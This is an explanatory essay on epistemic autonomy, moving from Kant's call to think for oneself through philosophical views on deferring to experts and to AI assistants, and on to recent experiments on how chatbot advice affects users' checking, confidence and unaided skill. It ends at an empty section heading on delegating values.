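# Epistemic autonomy: thinking for oneself amid experts and AI assistants

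## Kant's call to think for oneself, and the puzzle of relying on others

Epistemic autonomy means governing one's own beliefs and inquiries. A person has it to the extent that she judges for herself what is true and whom to trust. This idea is in tension with the fact that most human knowledge comes from testimony, which is anything learned from what others say or write. People know where they were born and what water consists of because somebody told them. They also often defer, believing something because another person says so, without weighing the reasons for it.

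Philosophers disagree about how much self-reliance autonomy demands. Matheson and Lougheed collect several definitions in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on the subject. Under the strictest, the autonomous person accepts only what she has found out with her own faculties. Elizabeth Fricker, who describes this ideal in order to reject it, thinks anyone who tried to live this way would be paranoid or deeply irrational. Thomas Scanlon's milder version allows the autonomous person to rely on another's judgment, as long as she can give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and weighs it against contrary evidence.

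The debate usually starts with Immanuel Kant's short 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What is Enlightenment?*

### The argument of the 1784 essay

Kant was replying to a clergyman, Johann Friedrich Zöllner, who had defended religious marriage in a Berlin journal and remarked that people should settle what enlightenment is before they start enlightening anyone. Kant answered that enlightenment is the emergence from self-imposed immaturity, and that immaturity is the inability to use one's understanding without guidance from another. A learned person can be immature in this sense, because the definition does not depend on how much someone knows.

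Kant calls immaturity self-imposed when it comes from a lack of courage and resolve rather than a lack of understanding. He says laziness and cowardice keep most people dependent well into adulthood. People who rely on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a physician for their diet need not think, so long as they can pay. Those who take over this work, whom Kant calls guardians, make sure that their charges regard independence as dangerous. He compares the charges to toddlers kept in a walking cart and warned of the dangers of walking alone. In his view the danger is small, because they would learn to walk after a few falls.

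Kant blames people for their own immaturity, which may seem harsh. Fleischacker (2015), in *Kant's Enlightenment*, traces this blame to Kant's moral philosophy, in which people are always free and so remain responsible even for handing their judgment over to others. Experts and clerics have an air of authority because the public grants it to them. Proops, in *Kant on Enlightenment*, adds that Kant does treat guardians as a partial cause of immaturity, but they contribute to it only by exploiting people's existing docility. He also notes that Kant exempts some people from blame. Children are immature by nature, and Kant's later *Anthropology* (1798) describes Prussian women as immature in a legal sense only, since the law required a man to speak for them.

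Kant thinks an individual seldom escapes immaturity alone, because he has grown fond of it and has had no practice in thinking for himself. A whole public is much more likely to succeed. Some people in it, even among the guardians, will always think for themselves and encourage others to do the same, so enlightenment is almost inevitable if the public has one freedom, to use reason publicly. Kant means the freedom to write as a scholar for the whole reading world. He calls the use of reason in a post or office private, and he accepts that it may be tightly restricted. An officer must obey orders on duty but may afterwards publish his criticisms of the army. A clergyman must teach the creed of the church that employs him but may write about its errors. Kant does not allow a church to bind itself by oath to an unalterable creed. He argues that one generation has no right to stop the next from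 correcting its mistakes, and that such a contract is void even if parliaments ratify it.

### The test of 1786

Two years later Frederick the Great, who had let scholars work freely, was near the end of his reign, and his heir had a reputation for mystical visions. Fleischacker argues that fear of what would follow was one reason Kant wrote a second essay, on what it means to orient oneself in thinking. In a note at its end, Kant turned "think for yourself" into a test. Whenever a person is supposed to assume something, she should ask whether she could make her reason for assuming it, or the rule that follows from assuming it, into a universal principle for the use of reason.

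The test applies to a person's reasons for a belief, not to the belief itself. In Fleischacker's example, a Lutheran stops resting his faith on private raptures and finds grounds that he can share with others. He may stay a Lutheran and still count as enlightened. Two kinds of grounds fail the test. One is "this is how it looks to me, so it must be right", which would lead people to trust visions that nobody else shares. The other is "an impressive person told me, so it must be right", which would let friendly strangers swindle them.

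A patient whose doctor tells her to eat less salt might believe the advice because the doctor has the relevant training, other doctors can check such advice, and she has seen no sign of dishonesty or confusion. As a universal principle, her reasoning is that people should believe competent speakers on matters of fact unless there is reason to doubt them. This principle does not undermine itself. Cohen (2014), in *Kant on the Ethics of Belief*, goes further and argues that the opposite policy, never believing testimony, fails Kant's universalization test. If everyone adopted it, giving testimony would become pointless and the practice would disappear, as promising would if nobody kept promises. Nor could anyone consistently want such a world, since everyone needs information from others. Kant also holds that people have a duty to learn how things look from others' standpoints, which would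 be impossible if they refused to believe anyone. Cohen concludes that people ought to believe testimony unless there are defeating conditions, meaning reasons to think the testimony false or the speaker unreliable.

Cohen argues that even an unusually gifted person could not manage without others' help, because talents differ too much in kind for anyone to have them all. Renouncing others' contributions would therefore mean renouncing nearly all knowledge. That seems right, but while it shows that blanket distrust is untenable, it doesn't help a patient tell a good doctor from a bad one. Kant himself was sceptical of vaccination, and *Kant and the Project of Enlightenment Today* starts from that fact to examine what thinking for oneself requires besides courage.

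Suppose a parishioner accepts a creed because her pastor says it is true and forbids anyone to question it. As a universal principle, this would mean believing whatever an authority forbids one to question. Rival churches can forbid questions about incompatible creeds, so anyone who followed the principle everywhere would have to believe contradictions, and a false creed could never be exposed as false. Because the problem is the prohibition, she can still believe the same pastor about when the church tower was built, just as one can believe the doctor, whose advice a second opinion might overturn.

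### Other people as a check on one's own judgment

In his lectures and later books, Kant listed the motto as one of three maxims: think for yourself, think from the standpoint of everyone else, and think consistently. He considered the last the hardest. Fleischacker explains that someone who merely repeats what she hears will pick up contradictions without noticing, while someone who trusts only her own impressions will think one thing today and another tomorrow. Consistency therefore takes long practice in adjusting what one hears and one's own impressions to each other.

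The second maxim makes other people a check on one's own judgment. Kant calls comparing one's understanding with that of others a necessary "touchstone" of correct judgment, and says that a man who sees in broad daylight what nobody beside him sees is on the way to madness. Censorship is therefore not only bad politics but also deprives people of books, their best means of correcting their own thoughts. This is a further reason why the remedy of 1784 is public discussion rather than solitary reflection. This check can fail. Everyone around Copernicus was wrong, and Kant thought agreement worthless in metaphysics, where he believed that all human beings suffer from the same illusions.

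Proops identifies a sharp difficulty in combining Kant's maxims. If two equally able and well-informed mathematicians disagree about a result, thinking from the other's standpoint seems to require each to move towards the other's view, while thinking for oneself seems to require each to keep their own. Fleischacker's reading eases the conflict somewhat. On this reading, people owe each other respect for shared methods of justification but need not adopt any particular shared belief, so the mathematicians should go back over the proof together. If they still disagree, Kant's maxims do not settle how far either should revise their view.

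### Does Kant rule out testimony?

Fleischacker argues that the passage about the book, the pastor and the doctor targets blind religious faith, with the pastor as the main example, though read on its own it seems to attack relying on anyone. His best evidence comes from Kant's logic lectures, which Axel Gelfert brought to other scholars' attention. There Kant says that testimony can give as much certainty as one's own experience, since both are open to error. For example, a person who has never been to Rome can know that it exists.

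Kant allows this reliance on others only in empirical matters, those that experience has to settle. He says in the lectures that when the understanding can work something out by itself, the authority of others is no proper ground for holding it true. This applies to morality and mathematics, though Proops notes that the lectures are inconsistent about mathematics. Since Kant regards religion as fundamentally a matter of morality, a person who takes her religion from a cleric fails to think for herself where she alone must answer for what she does.

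Kant's example of the doctor does not fit, because diet is an empirical matter, and Fleischacker concedes that the 1784 text treats reliance on others, including scientific experts, as what keeps people from enlightenment. To rescue the example, he suggests that a patient should be ready to decide that her doctor is a charlatan, and that she should take responsibility for what she does with good advice, because no medical fact determines how much pleasure to give up for a longer life. Proops is blunter and calls Kant's implication "too drastic", since paying a dietician is a sensible division of labour.

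Fleischacker is right that Kant thought testimony could yield knowledge, as the lectures and the 1786 essay show. His account of the doctor is less secure. Kant may reasonably have meant what Fleischacker suggests, but Fleischacker draws on Kant's other writings to soften a sentence that, read on its own, condemns the patient for not thinking about her diet at all.

### Delegation and steering

Kant's definition of immaturity covers two failures, which Proops distinguishes using two eighteenth-century devices for toddlers, the baby walker and leading-strings. A toddler in a baby walker is not, strictly speaking, walking, because the frame holds him up. A child in leading-strings walks on his own legs, but an adult behind him holds the reins and decides where he goes.

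The baby walker corresponds to delegation, letting another person or a machine do the thinking on a question. Thinking here means forming a belief because one appreciates the reasons for it. Someone who just adopts an expert's conclusion may gain a true belief, but has not thought in this sense. In a comic example from Kant's *Anthropology*, a scholar hears a servant scream that the house is on fire and replies that such things are his wife's concern.

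Kant uses the image of leading-strings for the prejudices with which leaders guide the masses. The image corresponds to steering, which is influence on what a person believes or attends to while that person still does the thinking. Proops also finds steering in the passage where an officer, a tax official and a clergyman each cry "Do not argue!". People who need that order can evidently reason and are inclined to do so, but someone else directs their reasoning. *Critique of the Public Sphere* likewise describes prejudice as a condition in which something other than a person's own reason directs her thinking.

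The separation clears up an oddity in Kant's definition, since telling people to resist guidance in using their understanding would make no sense if they could not use it at all. It also matters in practice. A person who delegates can usually say that she has done so, and could go back to judging the question herself. A steered person has taken the steps of judging for herself, and her conclusion may seem to her like any other she reached on her own.

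### Why think for yourself at all?

Kant's writings leave open whether we should think for ourselves even when we could openly rely on an honest and competent expert. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, describes a conflict between autonomy and the love of truth. On nearly every question, somebody else is better placed to find the answer, so a person who cares about the truth should usually ask someone else. Yet a life in which she hands over almost all her intellectual projects seems defective, even if she does so because she wants to be right.

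Matheson distinguishes autonomy in choosing which questions to pursue from autonomy in deliberating about them. Only deliberation is at issue, since a person may freely choose to ask about the climate and then simply adopt the experts' answer. Autonomous deliberation rules out deferring to others but not depending on them. In a phrase Matheson borrows from Nathan King, autonomy means thinking "for ourselves, not by ourselves". For example, a student who gets her data, concepts and training from others but assesses the reasons herself depends on them heavily without deferring.

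He also separates first-order questions about a subject from higher-order questions about whom to trust on it. "Is it morally permissible to eat meat?" is first-order, and "Whose judgment should I trust about eating meat?" is higher-order. Anyone who wants an opinion on the first question without thinking about it has to consider the second, or a still higher-order question about whom to trust in choosing an adviser. The puzzle concerns first-order questions faced by novices who have time to consult experts and can identify them. In some fields only an expert can recognise another expert, so a novice may have no choice but to think for herself.

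Within those limits, the case against thinking for oneself is strong. Matheson imagines a hockey fan, Stan, who hears on the radio that Wayne Gretzky would lead the National Hockey League in career points on assists alone, without his record 894 goals. Stan could add up the box scores himself, but he would waste his time and might miscount. Luna, who is studying nutrition, learns the molecular formula of caffeine from a chemist. If she tried to derive it from her own measurements, she would be more likely to lose the right answer than to confirm it. Matheson generalises with an amateur baker who wants a difficult dessert and has the cookery writer Martha Stewart at hand. If Stewart can make it, the amateur should let her, and if she can't, the amateur certainly can't. In the same way, a novice should adopt the experts' answer if they have one and suspend judgment if they are deeply divided,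 so her own efforts look useless at best.

Fleischacker's Kant has only a partial reply. He wants people to think about which authorities deserve trust, and he has a good argument that they must do so on questions of value, because no authority can settle which authorities on value to accept. But Stan and Luna have already met that demand. They have good grounds for trusting their sources, which would pass Kant's 1786 test, so the question is why they should do anything more.

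The baking analogy's weak point is that it considers only the finished dessert. Someone who wants to learn to bake gains nothing from being handed one. Matheson's own answer is similar, that deliberation can bring understanding, which mere deference cannot. Other philosophers start from how much an expert's verdict should count against one's own reasons.

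## Three views of when to defer to experts and to AI

### Deferring to the expert

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that it can be irrational to think for oneself. He believed that relativity physics was correct, but he had not examined the evidence, and after a losing struggle with first-year calculus he doubted that he ever could. He did have good reason to believe that other people had good reasons, and he thinks this is enough to make a belief rational. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

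Hardwig also denies that a layperson can regain her independence by checking on experts. If she asks other doctors about a cardiologist, she is relying on more experts. She may raise objections, but only the expert knows the field well enough to judge them, so she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her. Scientists are in the same position. He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how a given number in the paper came about.

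Hardwig allows some exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues.

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends pre-emption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace a layperson's own reasons on the matter. On the rival total evidence view, she should weigh the verdict together with those reasons. Zagzebski adapts her account from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. In her view, pre-emption is compatible with autonomy because the person has conscientiously judged for herself that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out on her own.

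Her main argument, also from Raz, is that someone who usually follows a better judge but sometimes goes with their own opinion will do worse overall than someone who always follows that judge.

### A worked example

Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a novice 60%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both will be right on 54 and both wrong on 4. The expert alone will be right on 36, and the novice alone on 6. They disagree on 42 questions, and the expert is right on 86% of those. When they agree, they are right 93% of the time. If the novice always defers, her accuracy is 90%. If she instead overrides the expert in a random quarter of their disagreements, she loses nine correct answers and gains one and a half, so her accuracy falls to 82.5%.

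On the total evidence view, she would give the same answers as under pre-emption. The expert's verdict carries odds of 9 to 1 and her own opinion only 1.5 to 1, so her opinion never changes the answer, but it does change her confidence. Under pre-emption she is 90% confident every time, whereas on the total evidence view she is 93% confident when she agrees with the expert and 86% when she doesn't. Both policies are accurate on average, but only the total evidence view lets her tell safer answers from riskier ones.

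Arnon Keren, who accepts pre-emption but not the track-record argument for it, points out that a novice who disagrees with an expert can also suspend judgment. Zagzebski replies that experts can suspend judgment too, so the novice should believe when they believe and withhold when they withhold. She grants that someone who hates falsehood more than she loves truth may reasonably withhold more often. For example, a novice who counts a false belief as seven times as bad as a true belief is good should believe the expert at 90% confidence, where the odds are 9 to 1, but suspend judgment at 86%, where they are about 6 to 1.

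All of this assumes independent errors. Suppose instead that the novice's opinions come from half-remembered lectures by the same expert and match the expert's verdicts 62.5% of the time, whether the expert is right or wrong. The novice is still right 60% of the time, but her opinion adds nothing, because the expert is right in 90% of cases whether or not the novice agrees.

### Objections to pre-emption

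An expert may lack evidence that the layperson has. A doctor may blame a patient's rash on a new drug without knowing that the patient never took it. The patient's evidence is then worth far more than the doctor's 9 to 1, and she should not believe the diagnosis. A defender of pre-emption can answer that she should tell the doctor and follow the revised opinion. But this doesn't work with an expert whose writing she has only read.

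In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger finds pre-emption especially troubling when the layperson and the authority already agree. Under pre-emption, a student who has proved a theorem and then learns that her professor accepts it would have to stop relying on her proof and believe the theorem because her professor does.

Deference can also trap people in a corrupt community. Jennifer Lackey has pressed this objection, and in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* she adds the problem of experts who prey on those who trust them. Under pre-emption, a person who grew up trusting such an authority would set aside the reasons that might have made her suspicious. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends pre-emption as a bar on using one's own reasons from within the expert's field, which leaves a layperson free to ask whether the expert is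 honest or qualified. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel also allows people to disagree with authorities, but only in a limited range of cases.

These replies help someone who has outside evidence of dishonesty. But people often first doubt an authority because a claim conflicts with something they can see for themselves, as when the world doesn't end on the date a cult leader predicted. Someone who has discarded her own reasons on the subject may not notice the conflict. The track-record argument is a good reason to adopt the expert's answer, but not to forget what counted against it.

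Zagzebski counts a satellite navigation system as an authority in her sense, though she thinks trust between people makes human authority stronger. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant with a good enough record on some kind of question would be an authority on it, and a user who overrode it on a hunch would usually do worse than if they had deferred.

### Deliberating as well

Matheson objects only to mere deference, in which a novice adopts the experts' answer and never thinks the question through. He imagines a logic student, Dana, who believes her professor that one of De Morgan's rules preserves truth. (One such rule turns "not both" into "at least one is not".) Later she sees for herself why the two forms are equivalent, and so adds understanding to the knowledge she already had.

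Understanding also helps people handle counter-evidence. Bill believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so, and the source relied on some studies. When Bill hears that those studies had serious flaws, he doesn't realise that his belief depends on them. If he finds a new study in favour of butter, he can't tell whether his source had already considered it, so he doesn't know whether to become more confident.

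Matheson thinks that even failed inquiry can be worthwhile. In one example, Carl reads up on climate change but can't follow the statistics. In another, Pam spends a summer on the problem of personal identity, where philosophers are so divided that she would not be justified in holding any answer of her own. Pam still learns the main positions and arguments, and Carl may too. Failure can also teach them humility about what they can work out alone.

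A novice who deliberates may talk herself out of a true belief. Carl, for example, might have taken his own confusion as a sign that the data were weak. Matheson advises novices to keep believing the experts while thinking for the sake of understanding, or to think first and then correct their conclusions against expert opinion. This advice is sensible but hard to put into practice, since it may require believing something on trust when one's own reading of the evidence suggests otherwise. He also concedes that deliberation is sometimes inappropriate. If someone's partner says that the dogs have already eaten, demanding evidence shows a lack of trust.

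Matheson doubts that one novice's thinking adds much to what society knows. But the Condorcet jury theorem, a result in voting theory, implies that many novices can add a good deal if they judge independently. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three will be right 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 41 will be right about 90% of the time, as often as the expert in the example. If all 41 defer to the same neighbour, the majority will be right only as often as that neighbour is.

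This gives people a reason to keep their own judgment separate even when they do not act on it. Some contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, report both their all-things-considered belief and their "independent impression", which is what they would believe if they set aside other people's opinions on the question. For example, a contributor might say that the arguments make her 70% confident that a charity's programme works, but that she is only 40% confident overall because several people who know the field doubt it. She should act on the 40%, but anyone pooling opinions should use her 70%, because the 40% already reflects the doubters' opinions and would count them twice.

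Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, similarly distinguishes two senses of rational belief. In the first, people aim at what is most probably true on all their evidence, including testimony. In the second, they rely only on objective evidence and argument, even if this makes their beliefs less likely to be true. The two equally able mathematicians whom Kant's maxims left in disagreement could therefore each suspend judgment in the first sense and keep their own result in the second.

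Someone who took this approach with an AI assistant would accept a reliable answer and then work through the reasons for it, as Dana did. If other people will rely on the user's own judgment, she should write it down before asking the assistant. If all five members of a hiring panel consult the same assistant first, they may end up with the same opinion instead of five separate ones.

### Depending well

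In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Neil Levy (2023) says he thinks the term "intellectual autonomy" is misleading. Philosophers who use it add that autonomous people rely heavily on others, yet the term seems to support calls on social media to "do your own research". Levy compares this to an imagined Twin Earth where philosophers praise a virtue of "shouting down", which means refusing to listen to others. They explain that a virtuous person shouts down only the right people at the right time, and that she should often listen respectfully. Their considered advice is the same as ours, but the name makes them too tolerant of people who interrupt and heckle.

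Levy would replace it with "interdependence", a term he takes from Heather Battaly for the disposition to think with other people and consult them. An interdependent person isn't servile, because she looks for signs of competence and consensus, considers whether her sources share her values, and notices when a claim is implausible.

Battaly counts autonomy and interdependence as two separate virtues because she thinks people can go wrong in one without going wrong in the other. In her example, someone who firmly believes that there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe is too autonomous, but not necessarily too reluctant to consult others, since nobody else is reliable on the question either. Levy answers that the believer does fail to depend on others as she should, because only experts could tell her that nobody knows. Battaly also suggests that a loner might do best where deceivers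 vastly outnumber reliable informants, but Levy doubts that anybody could think well in such a place.

Levy takes more seriously the worry that groups need independent thinkers, because people who see themselves as thinking with others might give in too easily or keep quiet about what they know. He replies that outside the laboratory, dissent helps only when institutions channel it, as anonymous peer review does. He adds that a critic who offers evidence and argument is still thinking with the people she criticises. But calling a lone dissenter "interdependent" stretches the word about as much as calling someone who defers "autonomous", which Levy had objected to. Battaly's two names avoid this problem, although Levy is right that even a lone dissenter has learned most of what she knows from others.

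In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, an open-access book that MIT Press published in October, Carter and Levy (2026) keep the word "autonomy" but rethink what it involves. They argue that any epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, tools, and technology. On their account, people govern their beliefs and attention through relationships and institutions, so autonomy needs scaffolding, meaning outside support that helps a person think well.

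Not every tool provides good scaffolding. In an earlier book, which Tweedt reviews in *Autonomous knowledge*, Carter argued that knowledge requires autonomy, so a belief that an external device forces on someone does not count as knowledge. An AI assistant could be good scaffolding if its users can still filter what it tells them, as Levy's interdependent person does.

### Artificial authorities

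This filtering may be harder with AI systems. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers whether people should pre-empt their own reasons when a system outperforms human experts. He is willing to call some systems epistemic authorities because he thinks authority depends on reliability, not on having beliefs. The case for pre-emption can then look stronger than it does with human experts, since a system does not get tired and may be more accurate in a narrow field. Lange still rejects pre-emption because he thinks the objections to it are also stronger for AI.

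Users who know a system's track record may assume that its answer already accounts for what they know, and so discount evidence they would have mentioned to a human expert. They may also miss its mistakes, because it does not show doubt as a person might, and algorithms may be shaping what else they see. Finally, a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with a system's bare diagnosis has no medical reasons for her conclusion. This applies more to software that classifies scans than to a chat assistant, which can give reasons on request, though the user still has to judge whether those reasons are sound.

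Lange proposes a total evidence view on which users defer by default. They should withhold or revisit their deference under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has shown its reliability.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system's answer plausibly leaves out.

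To illustrate the third condition, suppose two sources are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. When they disagree, each has only an even chance of being right, but when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. Agreement between two AI assistants is weaker evidence if their training text is largely the same, because they may make the same mistakes.

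When none of the four conditions holds, Lange's user gives the same answer as someone who pre-empts, but she has to keep using her own knowledge so that she can notice when a condition does hold. Lange thinks this would help specialists keep their skills, and that it gives people a reason, independent of moral or political values, to supervise AI systems. In 2025 he judged that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, although rigorously tested medical imaging tools came close. Greater accuracy alone would not be enough, because he also requires ongoing reliability checks and a way for users to detect problems.

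These conditions leave out differences between users. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Its typical features are figuring things out oneself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own competences, and believing conscientiously. They compare two users of Grammarly, a program that corrects writing. A nine-year-old has minimal autonomy when she uses it, while a professional editor keeps a high degree, presumably because she can recognise a bad correction.

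Lange's four conditions could give the same result for both cases, so the graded account adds a way to tell them apart. That account needn't count against letting the child use the program, because she may learn from it if she asks why it moved a comma. But if she accepts every correction and hands in clean essays, she risks what Bracker and van Woudenberg call "autonomy self-deception", in which people become dependent but still think they are competent.

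### Deferring about values

Levy leads the University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* project. Its description suggests that deferring to an expert about values, such as whether individual welfare should come second to the community, is much more problematic than deferring about facts, such as whether vaccines are safe.

Zagzebski thinks people can be justified in taking a moral belief on authority in the same way as any other belief, though she accepts that testimony can't give them moral understanding. Someone who thinks it wrong to eat meat only because a wise friend told her so doesn't understand why it is wrong, and may be unable to judge whether eating oysters is wrong too.

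The track-record argument is also weaker here. The expert's 90% depends on somebody being able to count correct answers. We can check doctors' judgments against whether their patients recover, but nobody keeps a comparable record for judgments about how to weigh liberty against welfare. Zagzebski thinks people can still recognise wisdom, and gives Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha as examples. But these three have admirers who disagree about many things, so a novice would have to choose which of the three to follow.

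People therefore have good reason to be more careful about deferring on values than on facts, though they can still learn from moral advice. Many questions that people might ask an AI assistant involve both. A patient considering an operation can take the survival rate and the usual recovery time from a reliable source. But how much pain she would accept for a few more years of life depends on her own values, and a bare recommendation to have the operation would decide that for her without her noticing. She would do better to ask for the odds first and then, if she likes, talk through the choice.

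## What happens when people let AI assistants think for them

Some people fear that AI assistants weaken their users' judgment, while others see them as a useful support for thinking. The two sides disagree about whether users still check the answers they get, whether they become worse at thinking without help, and whether they let assistants settle questions of value.

### Do users still check?

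Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

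In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when its advice was correct and 31.5% when it was faulty. Both figures include puzzles on which they never opened it.

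The 79.8% figure overstates users' gullibility, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points overall, or by about 27 points on the puzzles where people opened the chatbot, assuming it made no difference on the rest.

Access also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, and confidence did not fall significantly among those who happened to get more faulty advice. Some of this extra confidence was justified, because people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, five points more than people without it, even though about half of the advice was wrong. Correct advice raised the share of puzzles solved by 25 points and faulty advice lowered it by 14, so on these puzzles access would help on average if the chatbot were right more than about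 36% of the time.

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system can be the best policy when it is statistically better than the user. They distinguish "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, from offloading, in which a person hands over a task, such as a long division, but still directs the reasoning herself. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people who surrender don't realise they have handed over the decision. If so, surrender is as hard to notice as steering. But the researchers inferred surrender from wrong answers, so they also counted people who thought about a puzzle themselves and fell for the tempting answer.

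Even so, people could often have checked the answer easily. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. A good track record is a strong reason to accept an answer that one can't test, but a weaker reason when testing it takes only a few seconds.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% among the others, and followed correct advice slightly more often. So people can become more discriminating without becoming more distrustful in general. But incentives and feedback also improved their unaided answers, from 42% correct to 64%. With faulty advice, they got 46% right, compared with 31% for the others. Relative to unaided answers, faulty advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19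 points with incentives and feedback and 12 points without. There is no sign that the harm from bad advice shrank, though the unaided figures are based on only one puzzle per person.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because they expected a language model to get these wrong. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with AI available. In a later experiment, the advice appeared unrequested, as it does in many search engines, and the rate fell from 35% to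 1%.

Across the experiments that did not pay participants for accuracy, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and only 9.2% with it. The AI's advice must therefore have led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what users have reason to expect. Leading models the researchers also tried were often right on all but the hardest question, so someone used to a good assistant had some reason to trust this one. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

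Financial incentives changed behaviour only modestly. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, with a reminder before every question. People with AI declined 8% of the time, up from 2%, while people without it declined 41% of the time. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, losing an average of about six cents a question, compared with about half a cent for those without it. Declining more often would have reduced their losses, although people who trusted the assistant couldn't have known this in advance.

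### Does unaided ability fall?

A person who rarely checks an assistant's answers may still be able to work without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three randomised trials, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). Some participants practised with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant had been given each problem and its solution in advance, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three test problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

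| Trial | People analysed | Share solved after AI practice | Share solved by controls | Share skipped after AI practice | Share skipped by controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The largest difference in test scores, in the first row, is also the least reliable. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this threshold by copying answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions to begin with than the remaining AI users. If everyone excluded had scored zero on the test, both groups would have averaged about 0.55. This is an extreme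 assumption, but it shows how much the exclusions could matter.

The second fractions trial avoided this problem by excluding people based on a pretest that everyone took without AI. The two groups then lost similar shares of participants, about 12% and 13%. The AI group still scored lower on the test, but by 6 points instead of 17. Its skip rate was only slightly higher, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.24). The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner comes from the flawed first trial and the smaller reading trial, where the difference was significant. The evidence for lower scores is stronger, because all three trials found them.

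Liu and colleagues also asked the AI users in the second trial how they had used the assistant. Those who mainly wanted answers (61%) solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification (27%) solved 76%, about as many as the controls. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who chose hints may have been keener to learn. The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but its three easy problems were a poor measure of motivation. Participants who reported not using the AI at all solved 89%, well above the controls, although neither group had any help from AI. The most likely explanation is that people who ignored an available assistant were unusually able or motivated, and a similar difference could explain the hint-seekers' results.

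People who copied answers may have missed some practice, or found unaided work more tiresome afterwards. Both are more plausible than losing the ability to do arithmetic in a session of about 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. They tested participants immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts for a day or builds up over months.

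The longer-term evidence on deskilling, the loss of skill through disuse, is weaker but points the same way. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites research in which auditors who had mainly used decision-support software were worse at audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on such systems, they knew less about their customers and about how to do their work unaided. These studies compared people who already worked in different ways or relied on self-reports, so they can't show as clearly as a randomised trial could that the software caused the decline.

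Losing a skill does not always reduce a person's autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. The paper argues that deskilling disempowers people only if they need the lost skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. Buijsman and colleagues similarly think that a programmer can reasonably give up some ability to write code alone if she produces better code with an assistant.

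This is a good reply to the general fear of deskilling, but it doesn't cover every case. Liu and colleagues point out that children who never master fractions will struggle with algebra, so learners may still need a skill that adults can safely hand over. People also need some skill to notice when an assistant is wrong. An auditor who can no longer do an audit would have trouble recognizing a faulty one, and Lange's conditions for withdrawing deference would help her little.

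### Do people delegate their values?

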